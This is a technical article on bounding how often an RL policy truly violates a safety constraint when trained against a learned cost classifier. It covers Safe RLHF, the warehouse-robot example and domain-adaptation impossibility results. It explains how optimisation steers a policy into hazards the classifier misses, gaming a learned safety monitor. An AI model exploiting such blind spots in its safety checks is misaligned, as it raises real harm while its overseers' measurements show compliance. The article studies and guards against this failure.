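# Bounding true constraint violations when a policy is trained against a learned cost classifier

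## The quantities: true violations, predicted violations and visited states

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment step by step, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Often the agent must also avoid unsafe behaviour. For example, a warehouse robot should move goods quickly but keep out of spills. Engineers usually express this safety requirement as a constraint, a limit on how often the agent may do something unsafe.

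Developers often can't write down a formula for "unsafe", so they collect examples, have people or a simulator label them, and train a classifier to stand in for the real rule while the agent learns. They can measure the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, but training changes the policy and therefore the situations the agent encounters, and the classifier may be far less accurate on those. A bound on true constraint violations is an upper limit on how often the trained agent breaks the real rule, derived from what the developer knows about the classifier's errors and the situations the agent encounters.

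### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, and probabilities for the next state given the present state and action. A reward function $r$ scores each state-action pair for progress on the task and a cost function $c$ scores it for harm. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, so later steps count for less and infinite sums stay finite. The agent's problem, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state it, is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost stays within a limit $B$, the budget:

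$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B.$$

A task can have several costs, each with its own budget. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) uses this form to present SafeVLA, a method for training robot models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. One cost is enough for everything that follows.

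In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) distinguish soft constraints, where the budget is above zero and the agent may sometimes enter costly states, from hard constraints, where the budget is zero and it never may. They regard safety constraints as often hard. But their experiments use a very small positive budget, because their learned classifier outputs numbers strictly between 0 and 1, so no policy could meet a budget of exactly zero. When a learned classifier supplies the cost, a hard constraint therefore tends to become one that allows rare violations, and it makes sense to ask how rare they are.

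The true cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the state-action pair violates the real constraint and 0 otherwise. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use the same convention in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, reasoning that human evaluators can give a yes-or-no safety label more easily than a number.

### Where a classifier supplies the cost

In robotics the label is typically contact or failure. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a training method for a robot arm among obstacles. Its developers took 1,500 simulated trajectories for each suite of tasks, half of them with a collision, and trained a small network to predict, for each step of a proposed movement, the probability that the arm touches an obstacle. The policy then practises inside a learned video simulator, where these predictions serve as its cost. Each trajectory gets the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities. After each batch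 a penalty weight $\eta$ changes by the rule

$$\eta \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \eta + 0.05\,(\bar c - 0.2)\},$$

with $\bar c$ the batch average of the predicted cost and 0.2 the budget. If predicted contact runs over budget the penalty grows, and if it runs under, the penalty shrinks and the policy has more room to pursue the task. Real contacts appear nowhere in the rule, and the developers collected no further unsafe trajectories while the policy changed. The method does well where they tested it: on the benchmark level used for training, the average share of episodes that finished the task without a collision rose 8.25 percentage points above the strongest alternative. That is a measurement of particular policies in particular scenes, and it puts no limit on what another policy trained the same way would do.

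Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the same construction to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Here the state is a user's prompt and the action is a whole response. Crowdworkers labelled responses as harmful or harmless against 14 categories of harm and also ranked them by harmfulness. The team used these data to train a cost model, a network that gives positive scores to responses it classifies as harmful and negative scores to the rest. Fine-tuning then maximises a separate helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average cost score. The team first formulated the constraint to apply to every response, but limited the average instead because reinforcement learning could not readily enforce the stronger version. On their evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after three rounds of training.

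Later papers still use this design. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the cost model and the limit but replaces the reinforcement-learning step with a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

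In these systems, an average of raw scores is not a violation rate, because a few very harmless responses can offset a harmful one. Liu and colleagues report a fine-tuned model with a mean cost of −0.58, just inside their limit of zero, and a spread of 16.70. The model meets the constraint, yet a large share of its responses may well score on the harmful side. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, instead train their cost model on safe and unsafe labels, so its output is a probability. Below, the cost classifier $\hat c$ is any such model with a threshold applied, where $\hat c(s,a)=1$ means "unsafe" and 0 means "safe".

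### Counting visits

How often a policy breaks the rule depends on where it spends its time. The occupancy measure records this. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, a paper on what goes wrong when agents optimise imperfect objectives, write it in normalised form:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big].$$

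The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 at the steps where the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and 0 at all others. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor $1-\gamma$ in front makes $d^\pi$ a probability distribution over all pairs. If the run stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that its last pair is $(s,a)$. Chirra and colleagues leave the factor out, so their version adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, their values are 100 times larger, so it is worth checking which version each paper uses before comparing bounds.

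Now take the expected discounted cost, multiply it by $1-\gamma$, and group the steps by the pair visited:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a) = V(\pi).$$

The true violation rate, written $V(\pi)$, is the average of $c$ over the occupancy measure. Since $c$ is 0 or 1, $V(\pi)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends in violation. A budget $B$ on the discounted total becomes a budget $b=(1-\gamma)B$ on the rate, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a permitted rate of 0.02 corresponds to a discounted total of 2.

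$V(\pi)$ measures the share of time spent in violation, not the share of episodes that contain a violation. A robot that bumps an obstacle once in every long run has a low rate even though no run is free of collisions. The *SafeDojo* evaluation reports the percentage of episodes without any collision separately from the average number of steps in contact, and $V(\pi)$ is the same kind of measure as the second. Discounting also gives more weight to violations early in a run. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight of one at the first step. If late failures are the main concern, a $\gamma$ closer to 1 or an undiscounted average over a fixed horizon is more suitable, and the same algebra works for the undiscounted average.

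### Three terms

Replace $c$ by $\hat c$ in the average and the result is the predicted violation rate, $\hat V(\pi)$. This is the quantity that a training procedure can compute. Its distance from the true rate comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake, because for any single pair

$$c = \hat c + c\,(1-\hat c) - (1-c)\,\hat c.$$

If the classifier is right, both products vanish and $c=\hat c$. For an unsafe pair classified as safe, the first product adds the missing 1. For a safe pair classified as unsafe, the second product removes the surplus 1. Averaging each term over $d^\pi$ gives

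$$V(\pi) = \hat V(\pi) + M(\pi) - F(\pi).$$

$M(\pi)$ is the missed-hazard rate, the share of all visited pairs that are unsafe but classified safe. $F(\pi)$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of all visited pairs that are safe but classified unsafe. The identity holds exactly for any environment and any classifier. It also holds if $\hat c$ is a probability instead of a 0 or 1, but $M$ and $F$ are then averages of partial errors.

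The rates in the identity are all shares of the total number of responses, which is easy to get wrong. Pandit and colleagues ran two cost models on 1,000 labelled responses, 534 of them unsafe. Their own model caught 526 of the unsafe responses, missed 8, and flagged 22 safe ones. Its predicted rate is therefore 0.548, its missed-hazard rate $M$ is 0.008 and its false-alarm rate $F$ is 0.022, which gives a true rate of 0.548 + 0.008 − 0.022 = 0.534. The 8 misses are 1.5% of the unsafe responses, but using that figure for $M$ would give the wrong answer. The older cost model from Dai and colleagues is an extreme case of trading a high $F$ for a low $M$. It missed nothing on this set but flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses, and the identity again gives 0.956 + 0 − 0.422 = 0.534.

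False alarms only ever push the true rate below the predicted one. Dropping them leaves the inequality that a safety argument needs,

$$V(\pi) \le \hat V(\pi) + M(\pi).$$

The first term on the right is easy to estimate by running the policy, applying the classifier and counting the violations it predicts. The second requires the true cost on states that this policy visits, which the developer lacks. If the density ratio $w=d^\pi/\mu$ is limited, inequalities can be used to bound $M(\pi)$ from errors measured under the training distribution $\mu$. This is the distribution of pairs on which the classifier was fitted and tested.

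$M$ disappears under strong enough assumptions. Chirra and colleagues learn a binary cost from labels on stretches of behaviour. They prove that the bias of their idealised estimator consists only of false alarms, so a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true one. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state. But as they note, the policy changes during training and reaches states that the earlier feedback did not contain. The proof does not apply in those states.

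### What a predicted-cost budget controls

An optimiser that enforces $\hat V(\pi)\le b$ limits the first term of the identity but not $M(\pi)$. When a policy shifts a little of its time between states, the effect depends on the kinds of state involved. Moving time from a flagged hazard to a safe, unflagged state lowers both $\hat V$ and $V$, as intended. If the flagged state was a false alarm, the same move lowers $\hat V$ and $F$ equally and leaves $V$ unchanged, so the agent gives up reward without becoming safer. Moving time from a flagged hazard to a missed one lowers $\hat V$ but raises $M$ by the same amount, so $V$ does not change. The damaging move is from a safe, unflagged state to a missed hazard, which raises $V$ without changing $\hat V$. The optimisation favours this move if it brings any extra reward.

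Nothing here implies that training against a classifier must make $M$ worse, and Pandit and colleagues found a lower missed-hazard rate in a model trained against their own classifier. They compared its responses to 1,000 prompts with those of a model trained by the method of Dai and colleagues. The classifier passed 786 of the Dai model's responses, of which human experts found 72 unsafe, and 898 of the Pandit model's, of which they found 56 unsafe. The predicted rate, which training optimised, was therefore lower by about half (0.102 against 0.214), while the missed-hazard rate, which training did not optimise, was lower by less than a quarter (0.056 against 0.072). The two models also differ in how training penalised predicted cost. The Pandit model's true rate is between 0.056 and 0.158, depending on how many of its 102 flagged responses were unsafe.

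That 0.056 and the 0.008 from the labelled test set come from different prompts and from versions of the classifier with different training data, so the sevenfold difference in misses cannot be attributed to optimisation alone.

### The warehouse robot

We use a small numerical example throughout to isolate the effect. A warehouse robot encounters four kinds of state. Open floor and the loading dock are safe. A visible spill is unsafe, and the classifier detects it. Transparent plastic wrap on the floor is also unsafe, but the classifier misses it. Cost depends only on the state, so we can ignore actions. The budget on the violation rate is $b=0.02$.

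| | True cost $c$ | Classifier $\hat c$ | Training distribution $\mu$ | Policy One | Policy Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Visible spill | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Transparent wrap | 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Loading dock | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| **Predicted violation rate** | | | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Missed-hazard rate** | | | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
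| **False-alarm rate** | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **True violation rate** | | | 0.051 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

On the training distribution, the classifier is wrong only on the wrap, which makes up one visit in a thousand, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Both policies spend 1% of their time in visible spills, a fifth of the share in the training data, so both have a predicted violation rate of 0.01, half the budget. Policy Two's true violation rate is 0.011, well within the budget. Policy One's is 0.11, which is five and a half times the budget and more than twice the violation rate in the training data.

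Predicted cost does not distinguish the two policies, so the optimiser chooses between them by reward. If the wrap collects beside the packing stations and the quickest route to most orders runs past those stations, Policy One earns more reward, and a constrained optimiser that works correctly and converges will return it.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters that override a robot's planned action when a learned model predicts a failure. In one illustration, a simulated car must keep out of two regions, and the training data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the learned simulator simulates the car driving into that region, the car jumps to a safe spot outside it, so a filter that relies on this forecast classifies the manoeuvre as safe. The error comes from the simulator as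 much as from the failure classifier. Methods like *SafeDojo*, which compute predicted cost on trajectories from a learned simulator, are exposed to the same problem. Their estimate of $\hat V(\pi)$ can be off because the simulated occupancy measure differs from the real one. The identity still holds, but its first term is then no longer a simple count.

### A shift that the designer's own optimiser makes

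A classifier can fail when its inputs change, for example when the warehouse installs new lamps or switches to a supplier with glossier packaging. These external changes don't depend on where the classifier is weak, so they may or may not expose its errors.

Policy-induced shift is the change from $\mu$ to $d^\pi$ that the choice of policy causes. The warehouse and the true cost of each state stay the same, and only the time spent in each state changes. The training algorithm chooses that change partly from the classifier's outputs, so the classifier's mistakes help determine the distribution on which they count. The constraint keeps the optimiser away from detected hazards but not from hazards with $\hat c=0$. If hazards and reward tend to occur together, as when a route is short because it crosses a hazard that other people avoid, the search can drift towards the hazards that the classifier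 misses.

Laidlaw and colleagues document this pattern for rewards. In a traffic simulation, the average speed of vehicles is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimised a policy for average speed, the correlation broke down and the policy did worse on the true objective than the human-like driving it started from. They found the same in three other realistic environments. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy often improves true performance up to a critical point and then lowers it. These results concern rewards, but the same mechanism applies to constraints because a learned cost is also a proxy. The size of the effect may differ.

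Performative prediction, a neighbouring field, studies models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes this with a distribution map, which assigns to each deployed model the resulting data distribution. In its examples, drivers crowd onto the route that a navigation system predicts to be fastest, and loan applicants adjust their finances to suit a credit model. The cost classifier fits this scheme if the map is taken to be "run the constrained optimiser on $\hat c$, then take the occupancy measure of the policy it returns". But in constrained reinforcement learning the designer's own software reacts to the model, whereas drivers and applicants are outside the modeller's control. The true cost of each pair also stays fixed, whereas a high interest rate can change who defaults. Policy-induced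 shift is easier to handle in these respects than a change in the world, since the designer can inspect the new policy before deployment, run it in a simulator if a trustworthy one exists, or keep the optimiser close to $\mu$.

The obvious remedy is to label the states the new policy visits and retrain the classifier on them. In the warehouse, a tenth of the data from Policy One would be wrap, and a retrained classifier would presumably learn to detect it. Optimising against the new classifier would then change the distribution of visited states again. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this process, collecting new responses and labels and training a new cost model each time. The three cost models classified safety with test accuracies of 95.62%, 84.54% and 85.88%. The change in the policy explains at most part of the drop, because from the second round on the team also added prompts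 that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

The loop can settle at a model that already minimises the expected loss on the distribution its own deployment induces, so that retraining would return the same model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term "performatively stable" for such a model. For a cost classifier, this would mean that further rounds of labelling and retraining no longer change the classifier or the policy. $M(\pi)$ need not be small at that point, because even the best available classifier on $d^\pi$ may miss a hazard that its sensors cannot detect, however many labelled examples of wrap it has.

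## What test accuracy alone cannot guarantee

Suppose the engineers had collected the training data on days when no wrap lay on the warehouse floor. The share of wrap under $\mu$ would then be 0 instead of 0.001, and the classifier would score 100% in testing. It would still miss wrap, so Policy One's true violation rate would still be 0.11. A policy that parked permanently on the wrap would have a predicted rate of 0 and a true rate of 1. Test accuracy is an average over $\mu$, so it puts no limit on errors in states that have no weight under $\mu$.

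Including a little wrap in the training distribution hardly helps. At the original share of 0.001, the accuracy is 99.9%, but the parked policy's true violation rate is still 1. The test set may not contain any wrap, since 1,000 independent draws from $\mu$ include none with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. A bound on $V(\pi)$ therefore needs some assumption that connects $\mu$ to $d^\pi$.

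### What unlabelled visits add

Besides measuring test accuracy, developers can usually run the new policy in a simulator or a closed-off aisle and log the states it visits, without knowing which are unsafe. Domain adaptation is the study of this situation, in which a learner has labelled examples from one distribution, the source, and must classify unlabelled examples from another, the target. Here the source is $\mu$ and the target is $d^\pi$.

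In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) studied when labelled source data and unlabelled target data are enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target. They assume the developer knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, which rules out sampling error. Even then, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the data and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible labelling of the target. If the training data contain no wrap, a tenth of the visits in Policy One's log involve an unfamiliar surface. The true violation rate is 0.01 if that surface is safe and 0.11 if it is not, and a longer log would not help the developer determine which rate is correct.

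A cautious classifier could allow for both answers. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, analyse the drawback of this approach for classifiers that may return several labels when unsure. They construct two targets with identical source labels and identical unlabelled inputs, but the class occupies a different region in each. Any rule that reliably covers the class in both targets must return needlessly large sets in one. For a cost classifier, the equivalent is to flag every unfamiliar surface and accept the false alarms.

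### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers commonly make to get round this problem.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same.
- Small divergence: the unlabelled source and target look alike to the class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ under consideration, in that any two members disagree about equally often on both.
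- A good joint classifier: some member of $\mathcal{H}$ has low error on source and target together, so that $\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\,[\mathrm{err}_\mu(h)+\mathrm{err}_{d^\pi}(h)]$ is small.

Under covariate shift, a small divergence between the source and target distributions is not enough to guarantee learning on the target, and neither is the existence of a classifier that does well on both. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) states both results formally. In each case there are source and target distributions such that, for any learning algorithm and any finite number of labelled source and unlabelled target examples, some labelling satisfies the assumptions but, with probability at least 1/2, gives the algorithm a target error of at least 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss.

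The construction for the small-divergence case uses points on a line from 0 to 1, spaced a small distance $\xi$ apart. The source is uniform over the odd multiples of $\xi$, all labelled 0, and the target is uniform over the even multiples, all labelled 1. We can read 0 as "safe" and 1 as "unsafe". The classifiers are thresholds that label everything below some value unsafe and the rest safe. Covariate shift holds because each point has one fixed label. The divergence is only $\xi$ because any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains almost the same share of the odd points as of the even points. But a threshold at 0, which labels every point safe, makes no errors on the source and mislabels every target point.

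A better algorithm would not solve this problem. Suppose there is a second version in which the even points are safe. The algorithm receives the same data in both versions. Whatever labels it gives the even points, its error rates in the two versions add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The same argument applies to the warehouse when a good joint classifier exists but the divergence is large. Suppose the training data contain no wrap, the new policy spends all its time on wrap, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains one classifier that flags only spills and another that flags both spills and wrap. The first is perfect on both distributions if wrap is safe, and the second is if wrap is unsafe. Either way $\lambda=0$, but the developer cannot determine from the training data which classifier to choose. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example, in which no amount of labelled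 source data and unlabelled target data is enough to determine which of two features a classifier should rely on.

A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together suffice, and Redko and colleagues point out that the covariate shift assumption is then redundant. But $\lambda$ includes an error on the target, so nobody can estimate it without target labels. For a learned cost, it is more useful to keep the covariate shift assumption and replace the small divergence with overlap, the condition that the new policy goes only where the training data have been. Overlap fails in the construction on the line, where no target point is a source point. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu, 2018) shows that if labels stay the same and the target-to-source density ratio never exceeds $w$, a classifier's error on the target is at most $w$ times its error on the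 source.

Overlap does not make learning cheap in every case. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a density ratio of at most 2, a divergence of zero, and a class with only two members, "everything is safe" and "everything is unsafe", one of which is perfect on the target. One labelled target example would identify the right one. Without it, the algorithm needs at least

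$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|X|}$$

examples from source and target combined, where $|X|$ is the number of distinct inputs, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure. With $10^{12}$ inputs and both parameters at 0.05, that is about 894,000. Pagnoni and colleagues object that people read too much into this result, because the underlying task is already hard when source and target are the same. The objection seems right for the problem here. The developer already has a classifier with a measured error on $\mu$ and needs to know how much that error can grow, which the density ratio limits directly.

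### Letting the algorithm refuse

Perhaps an algorithm could inspect the visited states and decline to give a guarantee when they look too different from the training states. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) formalise this idea in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* with two requirements. Soundness means that if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has low error on the target distribution with high probability. Completeness means that the algorithm accepts with high probability whenever the training and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out an algorithm that always refuses. They obtain efficient algorithms for several standard classes of classifiers, assuming that some classifier in the class is perfect on both distributions and that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution such as a Gaussian.

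When no classifier is perfect on both source and target, no such algorithm can guarantee an error much below $\lambda$. The proof compares two targets whose inputs are distributed exactly like the source. The first target also has the source's labeling rule, and the second reverses every label. Completeness forces the algorithm to accept the first target. It receives the same data for the second, where $\lambda$ is 1, so it accepts that too, with a classifier that is wrong almost everywhere.

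Klivans and colleagues describe the case where every label is reversed as contrived, and a shift in the world would be very unlikely to cause it. But adverse cases deserve more weight than usual when the optimiser itself causes the shift.

The tests can also require very many examples, even when a perfect classifier exists. Consider rules over $d$ yes-or-no inputs in which switching an input on can never turn "unsafe" into "safe", for example when each input records an obstacle. For large $d$, any algorithm of this kind needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ training or target examples, which is about a trillion at $d=1{,}000$. A developer also cannot easily drop the assumption that training inputs follow a convenient distribution. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without this assumption the problem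 is computationally hard, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, even for classifiers that compare a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. The problem is just as hard for algorithms that may abstain on individual inputs. For these threshold classifiers, the difficulty disappears if the algorithm can request labels for inputs it chooses.

### Four assumptions and how to test them

Carrying an error measured under $\mu$ over to a new policy takes four assumptions. A developer can test each of them to some extent.

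1. The label depends on the state-action pair alone. A rule against blocking an aisle for more than a minute breaks this assumption if the recorded state leaves out how long the robot has stood there. To test it, mix matching pairs from runs of the old and new policies, have people label them without knowing their origin, and compare the labels. Another check is whether the classifier improves when its input includes the preceding steps. If it does, the missing variable belongs in the state.

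2. The training distribution overlaps with the new policy's visits. At a minimum, every pair with $d^\pi(s,a)>0$ must have $\mu(s,a)>0$, and a useful bound also needs a limit on the density ratio. Garg and colleagues include the minimum condition in their definition of covariate shift, whereas Redko and colleagues treat overlap separately, so a paper that assumes "covariate shift" may or may not assume overlap. If a small share of visits falls outside the training data, a bound can count it separately, as Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, do. A simple test is to train a second classifier to tell training states from newly visited ones and inspect those it separates most confidently. This can reveal gaps but cannot rule them out. If a kind of state never appears in $n$ independent training draws, its share under $\mu$ could still be as high as about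 $3/n$, at 95% confidence, or it could be zero.

3. The dynamics have not changed. If the developer measures $d^\pi$ in a simulator, or before the floor is repolished, the deployed robot may visit different states under the same policy. To test this, rerun a fixed reference policy in the deployment setting and compare its visits with the old records. The policy is the same in both runs, so any difference beyond chance comes from the environment. Comparing predicted with observed next states also helps to locate the change.

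4. The classifier's input distinguishes hazards from safe states. Here the developer needs a source of information that the classifier lacks, such as another sensor or a person who walks over and looks, applied to a random sample of states that the new policy visits and the classifier passes.

### A hazard that looks like open floor

So far wrap could have been a surface that the camera can distinguish but the classifier has not learned to flag. Now suppose that wrap looks exactly like open floor. The classifier receives an observation $o$ instead of the full state, and the chance that a state with this observation is unsafe is

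$$P_d(\text{unsafe}\mid o)=\frac{\sum_{s:\,o(s)=o} d(s)\,c(s)}{\sum_{s:\,o(s)=o} d(s)},$$

where $d$ is the distribution of visited states. The true cost $c(s)$ of each state is fixed, but the average depends on $d$, which the policy controls.

| What the classifier sees | $\mu$ | Policy One | Policy Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like open floor | 0.949 | 0.989 | 0.890 |
| Visible spill | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
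| Loading dock | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| **Chance that a floor-looking state is unsafe** | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Under $\mu$, the chance that a floor-looking state is unsafe is 0.001/0.949, or about 0.1%. Under Policy One, it is 0.10/0.989, or about 10%. Because this conditional probability changes with the policy, the covariate shift assumption fails for the classifier's inputs, although it still holds for the underlying states.

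The usual checks now give the wrong answer. Floor-looking states are only 1.04 times as frequent under Policy One as in the training data, and no other observation has a higher ratio, so overlap looks excellent. The loading dock is 100 times as frequent under Policy Two as in the training data, which looks alarming. A developer who relied on these ratios would approve Policy One, whose true violation rate is 0.11, and hold back Policy Two, whose rate is 0.011.

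Reweighting the test errors by the observed ratios does not help either. It gives Policy One a missed-hazard rate of about 0.00104, when the real rate is 0.10. Another option is to assume label shift, where the proportions of safe and unsafe states change but each group looks the same as before. Policy One's visible shares fit that assumption to three decimal places, yet it gives a missed-hazard rate of only 0.0002. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of assumptions to show that one data set can support incompatible error estimates. Ben-David and colleagues found pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, even though reweighting greatly improves learning in one and badly harms it in the other.

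The classifier's confidence cannot reveal the problem. Garg and colleagues predict error on new data by choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of test examples below it equals the test error. The predicted error is then the share of new examples below that threshold. Across image and text benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. In the warehouse, however, wrap and open floor produce the same image and therefore the same confidence, so the predicted error would be the same no matter how much of the floor was wrap.

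The joint error $\lambda$ does reflect the hidden hazard, but the developer lacks the labels needed to compute it. The best classifier for these observations flags only spills, with an error of 0.001 under $\mu$ and 0.10 under Policy One, so $\lambda=0.101$, five times the safety budget. Flagging everything that looks like floor would catch the wrap but raise the predicted violation rate to 0.999.

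A designer can also create this problem by compressing the classifier's input. Redko and colleagues describe 2019 work by Johansson and others on learned representations that make source and target look alike. Such a representation can still lead to poor target performance, partly because it is not invertible, so it may map different inputs to the same point and lose the detail that separated them. A cost classifier that works from a compressed image could miss wrap that the camera recorded.

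A small audit would be enough to catch Policy One. If a person checks 50 randomly chosen states from its run that look like floor, the chance of finding at least one piece of wrap is 99.5%. For 50 such states from the training distribution, the chance is about 5%.

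## Carrying the missed-hazard rate over to a new policy

Let $Z$ be the set of missed hazards, the state-action pairs with $c=1$ and $\hat c=0$. Its share of the training distribution is $m=\mu(Z)$, which a developer can estimate from labelled test data. Its share of the new policy's visits is $M(\pi)=d^\pi(Z)$, which the developer needs to bound. $Z$ doesn't change with the policy as long as the label depends only on the state-action pair. In the warehouse example, $Z$ consists of the wrap, with $m=0.001$ and, for Policy One, $M=0.10$.

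The developer doesn't know which pairs are in $Z$, since otherwise they would correct the classifier. A bound therefore has to hold for every set with share $m$ under $\mu$, and it can use only $m$ and some measure of how far $d^\pi$ is from $\mu$. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) treats the general problem of bounding an unwanted event's probability under one distribution given its probability under another. The unwanted event in that paper is a large gap between a learning algorithm's training error and its true error, but the inequalities also apply to missed hazards. The derivations below treat $m$ and the shift as known exactly, so any error in estimating them must be accounted for separately.

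### The maximum density ratio

Let $C$ be the largest value of $w=d^\pi/\mu$ over all pairs. Then

$$M(\pi)=\sum_{(s,a)\in Z}\mu(s,a)\,w(s,a)\;\le\; C\sum_{(s,a)\in Z}\mu(s,a)=C\,m.$$

The wrap is 100 times as frequent under Policy One as in the training data, and no other state has a higher ratio, so the bound is $100\times0.001=0.100$. The bound equals the true rate because the missed hazard is also the state with the highest ratio.

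The bound is proportional to $m$, so halving $m$ halves the bound. Pagnoni and colleagues use this to show that learning under a limited density ratio is feasible whenever ordinary learning is, because the learner can train to an error $C$ times smaller than the error it needs on the target. To bring Policy One's bound down to 0.01, the developer would need a classifier with $m=0.0001$.

The weakness of $C$ is that a single pair can determine it. Suppose the warehouse also has a service lift, which is safe and correctly classified. It accounts for one in ten million training visits and only one in ten thousand of Policy One's. The maximum ratio is now 1,000 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1.

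### Averaging the ratio

An average of $w$ is less sensitive to such a state. Write $\mathbf{1}_Z$ for the function that is 1 on missed hazards and 0 elsewhere. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$M(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,\mathbf{1}_Z]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[\mathbf{1}_Z]}=\sqrt{S\,m},\qquad S=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

The second moment $S$ is also the average of $w$ over the new policy's visits. For Policy One, $S$ is 10.84, of which the wrap contributes 10. The bound is therefore $\sqrt{10.84\times0.001}=0.104$. The service lift would add only 0.1 to $S$ and raise the bound to 0.105.

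This version wastes something when the shift is small. If the policy does not change at all, then $S=1$ and the bound is $\sqrt{m}=0.032$, although the true rate is still 0.001. Subtracting the means first removes the waste. Since $w$ averages 1 under $\mu$,

$$M(\pi)-m=\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(w-1)(\mathbf{1}_Z-m)\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}\,\sqrt{m(1-m)},\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)^2]=S-1.$$

Hence $M(\pi)\le m+\sqrt{\chi^2\,m(1-m)}$, where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of $d^\pi$ from $\mu$. For Policy One, $\chi^2$ is 9.84 and the bound is 0.100. The centred form is never worse than the uncentred one and requires the same information, so the only reason to use the uncentred form is convenience. Some papers put a factor of ½ in the definition of the chi-squared divergence, which would make Policy One's divergence 4.92.

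Both the second moment and the maximum ratio belong to one family. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives for any order $\alpha>1$

$$M(\pi)\;\le\;\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\,m^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

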